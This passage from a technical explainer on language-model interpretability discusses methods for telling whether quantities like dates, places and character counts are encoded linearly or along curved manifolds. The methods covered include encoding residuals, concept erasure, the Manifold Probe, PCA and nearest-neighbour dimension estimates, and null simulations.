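For the semicircle, v is (0.77, 0) and the residual is (sin z − 0.77z, cos z − 0.64). The first entry is a small S-shaped curve that never exceeds 0.22 in size. The second is an arch that is 0.36 in the middle of the range and −0.64 at both ends. The line accounts for a variance of 0.493 out of a total of 0.595, so the encoding fit is 0.83.

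The table compares this with the decoding fit for the five artificial encodings. The last column gives the share of the encoding residual that is orthogonal to v.

| Encoding | Decoding fit | Encoding fit | Residual at right angles to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even line | 1 | 1 | no residual |
| Logarithmic line | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Semicircle | 0.986 | 0.83 | 93% |
| Parabola | 1 | 0.79 | 100% |
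| Ten separate groups | 0.99 | 0.11 | over 99% |

The two fits agree only when the encoding is straight. Training a probe finds the combination of coordinates that best tracks z, so the decoding residual is as small as the curve allows. The residual of the encoding regression includes the error in every coordinate, even those the probe ignores. The difference is largest for the separate groups, because a line through ten mutually perpendicular points leaves nearly all of their variation unexplained.

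The encoding fit depends on the scale of each coordinate, but the decoding fit does not. Multiplying the parabola's second coordinate by 10 lowers its encoding fit from 0.79 to 0.04, and dividing it by 10 instead raises the fit to 0.997. The curve bends in all three cases. An encoding fit close to 1 therefore shows that any bend is small compared with the straight part, but later layers could still amplify it.

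### Testing whether the leftover is real

In real activations the averages are noisy, so even a straight encoding leaves a residual. A test for a bend has five steps:

1. Average the activations that share a value of z, or that fall in the same narrow bin.
2. Fit a + zv to the averages, giving more weight to those based on more activations.
3. Fit a second model that adds curved functions of z, such as z² and z³ or a spline (a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces).
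4. Compare the errors of the two models on averages from held-out items.
5. Repeat the procedure on simulated data with a straight encoding, to see how much improvement arises by chance.

Skipping the fourth step can make a straight line look bent. Suppose z runs evenly along a straight line from −1 to 1, and each of the 4,096 entries has independent noise with a variance of 0.01. With 100 activations per value, the noise variance in each average totals 0.41 across all entries, which is more than the line's variance of 0.33. The measured encoding fit is then about 0.45, even though the true fit is 1. On held-out averages, this noise adds the same amount to both models' errors, so the difference between their errors still measures the bend.

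A simple alternative is to split the items into two halves, compute the encoding residual separately in each half, and take the inner product of the two residuals at each value of z. Noise that is independent between the halves cancels on average, so the inner product estimates the squared length of the true residual.

It also helps to hold out whole values of z and fit a spline to the residuals at the neighbouring values. The spline will predict the average residual at a held-out value if the residual follows a smooth curve, but if the encoding consists of separate groups, it will fail when an entire group is held out.

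The simulated data in the last step must keep the straight part of the encoding. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent the quantities in arithmetic. They averaged activations by value, left out values with fewer than 30 examples, and shuffled the values 1,000 times. They kept only the directions in which the real averages varied more than in 99 percent of the shuffles. This is a good test of whether the averages depend on the quantity, but a straight encoding also passes it, with one direction kept.

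A better null for a bend keeps the fitted line and randomises the remainders. The researcher subtracts the line, a + zv, from every activation, flips the sign of each remainder at random, adds the line back and repeats both fits. Flipping signs removes any consistent bend but preserves noise that is larger at some values than at others. Shuffling the remainders among items would spread that noise evenly. Related items, such as songs by one artist, should all get the same random sign.

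### Along the line or off it

A real residual can come from uneven spacing or from a bend, and its direction distinguishes the two. If the encoding is straight, with the form a + g(z)v, the regression on z recovers the direction v, and the whole residual lies along v however uneven the spacing is. So a residual at right angles to v indicates a bend, if the rest of the activation doesn't change with z. To keep errors in v from producing a false residual, researchers can estimate v on half of the items and measure the residual on the other half.

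Comparing two linear readings of the same activations is a rougher version of this test. If the encoding is straight, every linear reading has the same spacing, apart from an overall scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues estimated how fast the gaps between powers of ten grow, first using principal components and then using partial least squares (PLS), a supervised method that looks for directions that covary strongly with the number. In GPT-2 Large, the growth factor was 0.58 with principal components (layer 18) and 1.15 with PLS (layer 17). In Llama-2-7B, it was 0.83 with principal components (layer 3) and 2.62 with PLS (layer 5).

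AlQuabeh and colleagues concluded that supervised linear probes may overlook uneven spacing. But if the activations lay on a single straight line, no linear probe could change their relative spacing, so the results suggest that the activations vary with the number in more than one direction. The extra direction may have little to do with magnitude, because larger numbers also take up more tokens. PLS put even random letter strings of matching lengths roughly in order, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.93. The difference in layers and overfitting by PLS could also explain part of the gap.

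Distances between averages are less helpful here because they discard direction. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B, Cacioli found that differences in the logarithm explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in the distances between numbers, while plain differences explained 14 to 32 percent. This is good evidence of uneven spacing, but it doesn't show that the numbers lie on a line, because a logarithmically spaced curve could produce similar distances.

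### Erasing a direction and probing again

Another way to look for leftover structure is to delete what a probe uses and train a new probe on the rest. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier and removes the component of every activation along the classifier's weights w. It repeats both steps on the result until no linear classifier does better than guessing. INLP was designed for categories but extends directly to linear regression.

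Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate male-biased from female-biased words by their embeddings, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small MLP still reached 85.0 percent. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

The number of INLP rounds turned out to be a poor guide to the number of dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that one projection, based on the difference between the class averages, blocked linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explained why by proving that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation.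 For a continuous quantity and squared error, the condition is that every entry of the activation has zero covariance with z. These covariances form a single vector parallel to v, so removing one direction is enough, whatever the shape of the encoding.

INLP can take more rounds because it removes w instead of v. Suppose the activation is (z + e, e), where e is an unrelated feature with the same variance as z. The encoding is straight, with v = (1, 0), but the best probe uses w = (1, −1) to cancel e. Removing the component along w leaves a multiple of z + 2e, and a new linear probe can still recover z from this with an R² of 0.2. Removing the component along v instead would leave only e.

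LEACE, the erasure method of Belrose and colleagues, uses both vectors. For a single quantity, its formula reduces to

x − v(ẑ − z̄) / R²,

where ẑ and R² come from the least-squares probe. The method estimates the quantity with w and subtracts it along v, which changes the activations as little as possible. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the commonest tag.

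After LEACE, a linear probe for z scores zero on every encoding, so the score can't show whether the encoding was linear or curved. The second probe must be nonlinear or predict something other than z. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of erasure in shared embeddings, also tests with MLPs because nonlinear information may remain when linear information is absent. The table gives the noiseless R² after erasure, with z centred on zero.

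| Encoding | Linear probe for z | Best nonlinear probe for z | Linear probe for z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semicircle | 0 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Parabola | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten separate groups | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

After erasure, even a perfect nonlinear probe for z can't detect the bend in the semicircle. Only cos z remains, and it is the same for z and −z, so the best estimate is always the midpoint of the range. A linear probe for z² detects the bend easily. Erasing first also removes the false positive on the logarithmic line. The score for z² falls from 0.14 to 0 there, because a straight encoding has nothing left that depends on z.

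An encoding may not be curved even if an MLP can still recover the quantity after the linear fit is removed. The averages for two genders always lie on one line, so the MLP's 85.0 percent accuracy on word embeddings must reflect some other difference between the groups, such as how widely or in what pattern their words are spread. An MLP could likewise estimate dates if activations were more scattered for early years than for late ones. Repeating the test on held-out averages instead of individual activations removes most of the information about spread.

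Finding no signal after removing the fitted direction is stronger evidence of a one-dimensional encoding when the property is binary than when it is continuous. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, trained classifiers on token embeddings to predict whether a word takes "a" or "an". A single direction gave over 99.8 percent accuracy in all three models. After they removed it, a new linear classifier and an MLP were both near chance, which supports their conclusion that the property occupies one dimension. If probes for a continuous z itself gave the same result, z could still be encoded along a semicircle.

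### The Manifold Probe

All these tests require the researcher to choose which functions of z to look for. Modell's Manifold Probe learns these functions from the data by combining a decoding regression with an encoding regression.

The decoding regression looks for a function f(z), probe weights w and a constant b that minimise the average of

(f(z) − w·x − b)².

The method first finds f₁, the function of z that a linear probe can predict best. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but trivial solution. The method then finds the most predictable function that is uncorrelated with f₁, then the most predictable one uncorrelated with both, and so on.

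The encoding regression finds the direction in which the activations move as each function changes. For fₖ, it chooses the vector uₖ that minimises the average of ‖x − uₖfₖ(z) − c‖², where c is a constant vector. The solution is the average of fₖ(z)(x − x̄). The estimated curve is then

φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

This recovers the centroid curve because a linear probe can output only weighted sums of the curve's coordinates. The functions f₁ to f_d therefore span the same space as those coordinates, and the encoding regression fits the direction corresponding to each function.

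On a straight encoding, the Manifold Probe should find only one readable function, the position g(z) along the line. Any function uncorrelated with g has an expected R² of zero, so a second readable function is evidence of a bend, however the values are spaced along the line. This makes the method more sensitive than adding the scores for z and z². On the semicircle with noise of variance 0.3, where that sum was an inconclusive 0.86, the Manifold Probe's two functions would be sin z (R² = 0.625) and cos z (R² = 0.24). A straight encoding could produce the second score only through estimation error.

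With a finite dataset, a completely free f could match the noise at every value of z. Modell builds f from cubic B-splines, which are smooth, overlapping bumps, and adds the penalty

λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The second derivative f″ is large where f bends sharply, so the penalty favors smooth functions. A second penalty, λ_w‖w‖², keeps the probe weights small, as in ridge regression. For f(z) = z, the second derivative is zero and so is the first penalty, which slightly favors the quantity itself over other functions of it.

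For fixed penalties, the whole sequence of functions comes from one eigenvalue problem. Let each row of the matrix H hold the values of the spline bumps for one item, and each row of X hold that item's activation, both with their averages subtracted. The values of f are then Hβ for some list of coefficients β. For a given β, the best probe is a ridge regression, whose predictions are AHβ with A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ. Substituting these predictions leaves a quantity that depends only on β:

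βᵀMβ, with M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S,

where S is the smoothness penalty in matrix form. Minimising this while keeping the variance of f at 1 gives

Mβ = νΣβ, with Σ = HᵀH/n,

where n is the number of items. The solution with the smallest ν is the most readable function, the next smallest gives the second, and so on. Apart from the penalties, ν/n is the share of the variance in f that the probe fails to predict in the training data.

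To choose the penalties, Modell alternates between two ridge regressions, one that fits w with f fixed and one that fits f with w fixed. At each step, Modell sets the penalty using a standard statistical criterion. Modell proves that, under mild conditions, the alternation converges to the solution of the eigenvalue problem.

### When other features change with the quantity

The Manifold Probe assumes that z varies independently of everything else in the activation. If other features change with z, they distort the estimated curve, just as they distort the centroid curve, and can make a straight encoding look bent. The encoding residual and the erasure tests have the same weakness.

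Kumar and colleagues tested how often a quantity's apparent shape depends on related quantities. They gave sums and products of numbers below 100 to GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations at the final equals sign. For each quantity, such as a digit or a carry, they compared named shapes with a cubic polynomial. They then projected out the directions of a list of related quantities and compared the fits again. If the shape's advantage over the polynomial grew, they counted the shape as the quantity's own. Otherwise, they counted it as inherited.

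Kumar and colleagues classed 81 percent of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing as inherited. The last digit of a product is a clear example, and they classed its shape as inherited in all 30 cases. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the factors' last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, already determines the final 1. The average activation for each last digit is therefore a weighted mean of the average activations for the digit products that end in it.

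Arithmetic is an especially hard case because its quantities are exact functions of one another. The 81 percent also depends on which related quantities the researchers listed, and projecting those out can remove part of a real encoding. Dates and places are less closely related to other features, so their share could be much lower. Even so, a researcher who finds a bend in the encoding of dates should check whether it remains after removing features such as the type and popularity of the work.

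### Dates and places in Llama 2-7b

Modell applied the Manifold Probe to two datasets from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. After filtering, one contained 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other contained 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Modell trained the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The splines for dates had 280 knots (the points where their pieces join), or four per year, so the smoothness penalty rather than the number of pieces limited how detailed the functions could be.

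The most readable function of time that the Manifold Probe found was nearly identical to the release year, and its test R² was close to that of an ordinary ridge probe at every layer. This supports the earlier finding that the year is linearly readable. The Manifold Probe also found other readable functions, which an ordinary probe for the year would miss.

To interpret the functions, Modell took the top five at layer 16 and applied a Varimax rotation, which recombines them so that each is close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. A straight encoding could not produce even these modest scores, because it makes only one function of time readable.

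For places, three functions were much more readable than the rest, and the best of them had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude. Modell rotated the top 32 functions and found that many of them then corresponded to individual states. For both dates and places, readability increased through the first half of the network, then levelled off.

If the independence assumption holds, the functions for single states rule out a flat two-dimensional map, but they don't show that the encoding is a smooth curved sheet. An encoding with a separate direction for each state would also make state membership readable. The Manifold Probe would fit a smooth surface through those isolated points because its splines and penalty force the fit to be smooth. Testing the probe on places from a state left out of training would help distinguish these explanations.

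Modell also used a three-dimensional version of the fitted curve to steer the model at each of its 32 layers, with 1,400 test works, 200 from each decade. Each intervention added 100 times φ̂(z) to the activation at the title's last token, and Modell recorded the probability of each year in the model's answer to a prompt about the release date. With 70 target years at each of the 32 layers, this made 2,240 interventions per prompt.

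The probability of an answer within two years of the target peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work came out. It dropped sharply after layer 15 and returned to its normal level by layer 20. Success also varied a lot with the target year. The model still answered with a valid year almost as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s.

These results show that the directions found by the Manifold Probe affect the model's answers. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the bend, because the experiment did not compare steering along the curve with steering along a straight line. The steering vectors were also 100 times longer than the fitted displacements, so the altered activations ended up far from the curve.

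The Manifold Probe needs many more examples than activation dimensions. The experiment on dates used about 14,750 training works for 4,096 dimensions, or 3.6 per dimension. Modell estimates that probing state-of-the-art models might require tens of thousands of examples. For smaller datasets, Modell suggests first reducing the activations to their leading principal components, although this can discard a bend that accounts for little of the variance.

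## Counting intrinsic and embedding dimensions

A researcher can also look for a bend without training a probe, by counting the dimensions the encoding occupies. Straight and curved encodings both have an intrinsic dimension of one, so an embedding dimension greater than one is evidence of a bend. The two dimensions require different estimators, and both types of estimator can be badly wrong on real activations.

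### Embedding dimension from principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. For a centroid curve, it gives variances λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, …, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Without noise, the embedding dimension is the number of variances above zero.

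Noise makes every variance positive, so researchers use softer counts. One is the number of components needed to reach a fixed share of the total variance, often 95 percent. Another is the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If D of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, PR is exactly D, and a tiny extra variance hardly changes it.

On the semicircle, the variance is 0.5 along the first coordinate and 0.095 along the second. PR is therefore 0.595² / (0.5² + 0.095²), or about 1.4. The table gives the noiseless results for all five artificial encodings.

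| Encoding | Variance in first component | Components for 95% | Participation ratio | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even line | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic line | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 84% | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Parabola | 79% | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ten separate groups | 11% | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Uneven spacing doesn't affect these counts, so the logarithmic line doesn't cause a false alarm here, as it does when researchers compare linear and nonlinear probes. But the counts depend on scale. Shrinking the parabola's second coordinate by a factor of ten lowers its PR to 1.005, and the 95 percent rule then gives one dimension, although the curve still bends. A high count also doesn't imply a curve, as the separate groups show. Neither count measures how sharply a curve bends, and measuring that requires measures of path length.

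### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

Estimators of intrinsic dimension measure how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with the radius searched. When the radius doubles, the number of neighbours roughly doubles on a curve, quadruples on a surface, and grows by a factor of 2ᵈ on a d-dimensional manifold.

Let Tᵢ(x) be the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour. If the points lie at random with roughly even density near x, the chance that a neighbour closer than T_k lies within u·T_k is uᵈ. Maximising the likelihood of the observed distances gives the Levina-Bickel estimator:

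d̂(x) = 1 / [average of log(T_k(x)/Tᵢ(x)) over i = 1, …, k − 1].

The researcher then combines the estimates from all points. TwoNN is the special case that uses only the two nearest neighbours:

d̂ = 1 / [average of log(T₂/T₁) over all points].

About half of the points on a curve should have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest, compared with about a quarter on a surface. Suppose that for five points the ratios of the second distance to the first, T₂/T₁, are 1.2, 5, 2, 1.6 and 8. Their natural logarithms are 0.18, 1.61, 0.69, 0.47 and 2.08, which average 1.007. TwoNN estimates the dimension as the reciprocal of this average, 0.99.

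These estimators fail on values with regular spacing. On the even line, every number from 2 to 99 has its two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the logarithm of the ratio of those distances is zero. Only the two ends contribute, log 2 each, and TwoNN gives 100 / (2 log 2), or about 72 dimensions. On the logarithmic line it gives 18.5. Applying TwoNN to the average activations for consecutive years or counts could give a similarly absurd answer.

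Using individual activations avoids the regular spacing but introduces noise. Suppose each of 4,096 entries has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two activations for the same number are then typically about 9 apart, while the even line is only 2 long. Noise therefore almost entirely determines both an activation's nearest neighbours and the dimension estimate.

For a known quantity, there is rarely any doubt that the intrinsic dimension is one, because the value alone locates a point on the centroid curve. The test for a bend therefore depends mostly on the embedding dimension.

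### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues give the most detailed example of such a count in their study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has used since the last newline, although its input tokens don't come with their lengths. The researchers removed all newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

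To find the shape of the representation that gave the linear probe its R² of 0.985, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 percent of the variance. The averages formed a helix-like shape in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

They found the same curve with two other methods. The first used a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions trained so that only a few are active on any token. Ten of its features tracked the count, each over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. The ranges widened as the count grew, and usually two features were active at once. When they rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

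The second method used 150 logistic probes, one for each count. Their typical error was 5 characters, and six components accounted for 82 percent of the variance in their weight vectors. Probe vectors can lie on a curve even when the encoding is straight, so this result would be weak evidence by itself, but the 150 averages don't depend on any probe.

In all three sets of vectors, those for nearby counts were similar, those further apart had negative similarity, and those further apart still had positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and attribute it to the limited number of dimensions. With 150 dimensions, the vectors can be arranged so that each count resembles only its closest neighbours exactly as intended, but with fewer they can only approximate this.

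A circle with a very narrow target pattern shows how the compromise works. Keeping only the five strongest components leaves a constant and two harmonics, so the similarity between points an angle θ apart is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

The similarity is 1 at θ = 0, falls to zero at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. The curve with these similarities has ripples. Gurnee and colleagues found ripples like these in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six closest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others.

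They see the rippled curve as a trade-off between capacity and resolution. A separate dimension for every count would use too much of the activation space. On a single line, 150 counts would be either very close together or spread over a huge range of vector lengths. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length. This explanation is plausible, but the simulation shows only that such a trade-off can produce ripples, not that it produced these. Karkada and colleagues' explanation for dates, based on word co-occurrence, does not apply directly because the text never states the character count.

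Interventions showed that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing the leading components of the averages from one early layer greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a newline, and had little effect otherwise. In another experiment, the prompt ended 42 characters into a line with a limit of 50, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers replaced the average activation for the original count with the average for another:

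x_new = x − μ_original + μ_c.

They made this change at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

The attention heads that rotate the count curve relative to the line-width curve read the width from newline tokens. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between the probe vectors for count and width is at most about 0.25 and peaks where the two are equal. The rotation raises the peak to almost 1 and moves it to counts slightly below the width, so these heads attend to the newline just before the line is full.

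A single such head can't measure the remaining space. The first that Gurnee and colleagues examined gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of three heads' outputs is a curve in two dimensions with evenly spaced values. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

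The curve for the count itself also appears only when the outputs of several heads are added together. A single head applies a linear map to a weighted average of its inputs, and the output of each important head in the first layer lies almost along a straight line.

Part of the shape could come from the dataset. A count of 140 occurs only in documents with lines at least that wide, so the averages for high counts come from a narrower set of documents. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents line width only at newline tokens, which limits this problem, although some count features split by line width. The interventions make it unlikely that the six dimensions are mainly a by-product of the sampling.

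### Estimates that describe the dataset

Gurnee and colleagues could count the dimensions of one quantity because they averaged over everything else. Many studies instead estimate the dimension of raw activations, which combine topic, grammar, word identity and much more, so their results depend heavily on the choice of texts.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) gives an example of how the mix of words in a sample can affect the estimated dimension. It uses GRIDE, a TwoNN-like estimator that compares each point's distances to its (k/2)-th and k-th neighbours. In 10,000 samples from Qwen3-8B, nouns had a much higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer, but the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 different words from each class and 400 samples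 per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

This happens because activations for the same word tend to cluster together. With N samples of n different words, each word has N/n samples. If k is smaller than N/n, all k neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate measures how that word's activations vary between contexts. If k is larger, some neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate starts to measure how words differ. Osman and colleagues predicted that the change would begin at n = N/k, which is about 78 words for k = 128. They confirmed this at six values of k from 16 to 512 without fitting any parameters.

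A dataset of dates could have the same problem. If it had 100 names for each year and the activations clustered by year, an estimate from fewer than 100 neighbours would measure how names within a year differ. An estimate from more neighbours would begin to include differences between years, but neither estimate would show whether the years lie along a straight line or a curve.

### Why the estimates rise across layers

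Many studies report that the estimated intrinsic dimension rises in a network's early layers and falls later, and some interpret the rise as the formation of abstract concepts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise this way.

Their proof uses the pointwise dimension, which is also what TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator aim to measure. If μ(B(x, r)) is the share of the data within a distance r of the point x, the pointwise dimension is

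d(x) = limit of log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r shrinks to zero.

A layer f is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor L. All data within r of x therefore end up within L·r of f(x), so that neighbourhood of f(x) contains at least as much of the data as the original neighbourhood of x. L has no effect on the dimension in the limit of small r, so the dimension at f(x) can't be higher than at x. Linear layers, ReLU, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded.

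The estimates nevertheless rose in the early layers of both vision and language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Schulte and Rügamer traced this to the distances from each activation to its near and far neighbours, which grow by similar amounts in these layers. The ratios of these distances therefore shrink towards 1, which raises the estimates. For example, if the distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours grow from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5, the point's contribution to the estimate rises from 1/log 2, or 1.4, to 1/log 1.25, or 4.5. The estimates also closely followed the entropy of the PCA variances, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

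The theorem is less decisive for language models than for networks that process a whole image at once. Studies of language models usually take only the activation at the last token, but that token's activation in the next layer also depends on the earlier tokens. The dimension at the last token could therefore rise as the model combines information from the prompt there, without violating the theorem.

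Schulte and Rügamer also argue that the true intrinsic dimension is zero in every layer of a language model. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts form a countable set, as do the activations they produce, and any countable set has dimension zero. This is correct but concerns infinitely small distances. The 150 averages for character counts are also isolated points with dimension zero, yet a curve describes them well at the distances that matter for distinguishing counts.

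These results are a reason not to treat a nearest-neighbour estimate, or its rise across layers, as the number of independent quantities in a model. They don't weaken PCA evidence of a bend, because a Lipschitz layer can raise the embedding dimension. For example, a layer that maps z to (z, ReLU(z)) bends a straight line at zero, which raises the embedding dimension from one to two but leaves the intrinsic dimension at one.

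### Finite samples and noise

PCA has biases of its own. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio is too low when the sample is small. For P inputs and Q neurons, under simplifying assumptions, they find that

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true.

With 150 inputs and 4,096 neurons, a true ratio of 100 would appear as about 59. The bias is much smaller for a curve in a few dimensions, where a true ratio of 6 would appear as roughly 5.8.

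The bias arises because both parts of the ratio are averages of products of four entries from the table of activations. Apart from centring, the denominator averages

x_iα · x_jα · x_iβ · x_jβ

over pairs of inputs i and j and pairs of neurons α and β. When i and j are the same input, the product is a square and can't be negative, which inflates the average. Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over different inputs and different neurons.

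Noise usually has the opposite effect and matters more for centroid curves. In the earlier example of noisy averages on an even line, the noise has more total variance than the line. With 100 values, it is spread thinly over 99 directions. The participation ratio is then 4.6, and reaching 95 percent of the variance takes more than 80 components, even though the encoding is straight.

Chun and colleagues remove this effect by measuring the same inputs twice and taking the entries in each product from different measurements, so that independent noise averages out. For a centroid curve, a researcher can get the two measurements by splitting the documents into halves and averaging each half.

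### Arches and waves

Plots of the first two principal components often show an arch, and later components often look like waves of increasing frequency. Statisticians have seen this arch, called the horseshoe effect, in archaeology, ecology and psychology. It can come from a real bend in the data, but the analysis can also produce it without one.

In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. For each pair of members, they measured the share of 669 votes on which the two disagreed, d, and converted it to 1 − exp(−d), which gives less weight to differences between distant pairs. Multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match a given table, then produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

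To explain them, Diaconis and colleagues considered legislators at equal intervals along a line from 0 to 1. With their exact distances, the method would recover the straight line. With the converted distances, the first two coordinates of a legislator at x are close to multiples of

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

The first coordinate rises from one end of the line to the other, while the second rises and then falls, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The original positions lay on a straight line, and the bend came from a distance measure that levels off.

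PCA on activations does not involve such a conversion. Without noise, a straight encoding gives exactly one component, so an arch in the averages means that the averages bend. A straight encoding can still produce an arch if a researcher first converts the activations into similarities that level off with distance.

Training can also produce this kind of levelling off. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the similarity between the vectors for two years falls exponentially with the time between them. Diaconis and colleagues used the same function, and it gives the same first wave when the co-occurrences decay at the corresponding rate. They applied it to the distances, whereas in Karkada and colleagues' theory it describes the learned vectors, so the arch is a real bend in the encoding even though time is one-dimensional.

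An arch suggests that values change gradually instead of jumping between groups. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data*, a study of gene activity in single cells, found a horseshoe in simulated data where the active genes changed gradually from cell to cell. It found none when the cells fell into separate blocks.

### Phantom oscillations

Waves can also appear when the data contain nothing wavelike. Shinn (2023) called these phantom oscillations. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, attribute them to signals that are smooth in time or space, or shifted relative to one another.

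The effect of shifts follows from a short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose every neuron i responds with the same signal z(t), scaled by aᵢ, so the responses lie on a single line. If researchers record the neurons in separate sessions, each response may start slightly early or late, by a time τᵢ. For small shifts,

yᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

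The second term adds a new direction, along which the responses follow the slope of the signal, so PCA finds two components instead of one. This problem doesn't arise in language models, because researchers can record every entry of an activation at once.

Smoothing is a more realistic danger when studying language models. It can turn noise into waves, although it can't bend a straight encoding, since an average of points on a line also lies on the line. In the noisy example above, suppose the researcher replaces each average with the mean of the averages for the 11 closest numbers. The noise variance falls by about a factor of 11, and the line now accounts for about 91 percent of the total variance. But neighbouring numbers now share most of their noise, so the remaining noise forms smooth waves, and reaching 95 percent of the variance takes about five components. The result could easily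 be mistaken for a gently rippled curve like the one for character counts.

The averages for neighbouring values can share noise even without deliberate smoothing. If the same documents supply the activations for counts of 40, 41 and 42, the peculiarities of those documents affect all three averages.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues explain in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) that phantom oscillations usually have a different frequency in each component, with slower waves accounting for more variance. They found a helix in the activations of a network trained on nuclear physics, and argued that it was real partly because it had other structure, such as a split between even and odd numbers of protons. Karkada and colleagues predict the same pattern of frequencies and variance for language model encodings that really are curved, so the pattern can't show whether a language model's oscillations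 are phantom.

### A simulation that separates bends from noise

A null simulation shows what the same analysis would find if the encoding were straight. Some existing nulls simulate something other than a straight encoding. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), for example, compares trajectories in language models with random walks that have the same step sizes but random directions. In a model with 135 million parameters, the real trajectories needed 13.1 components to reach 99 percent of the variance and the random walks needed 14.7, so the low count was mostly due to the small steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real trajectories needed 82.8 components and the random walks only 51.3.

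Random walks also produce waves. For a long walk with equal steps in a space with very many dimensions, the variance of the k-th principal component is proportional to 1/k². The first component holds 61 percent of the variance, the first two hold 76 percent, and it takes 12 to reach 95 percent. The averages for character counts need only six, so they follow a smoother path than a random walk. But this comparison can't show whether an encoding bends, because a random walk isn't straight either.

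A null simulation for a bend has to combine a straight encoding with the real noise. The simulation described for the encoding residual, which randomly flips the signs of the remainders, does this if the straight part is replaced with the projection of the averages onto their first principal component, which allows any spacing along the line. All activations from one document get the same sign, which preserves the noise that neighbouring values share. The researcher averages, smooths and scales the simulated activations exactly like the real ones, runs PCA, and counts how often in 1,000 repeats the second component has at least as much variance as in the real data.

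If smoothing or shared documents produced the waves, the simulations will contain waves of about the same size. If the real second component is larger than in nearly all the simulations, noise is unlikely to explain it.

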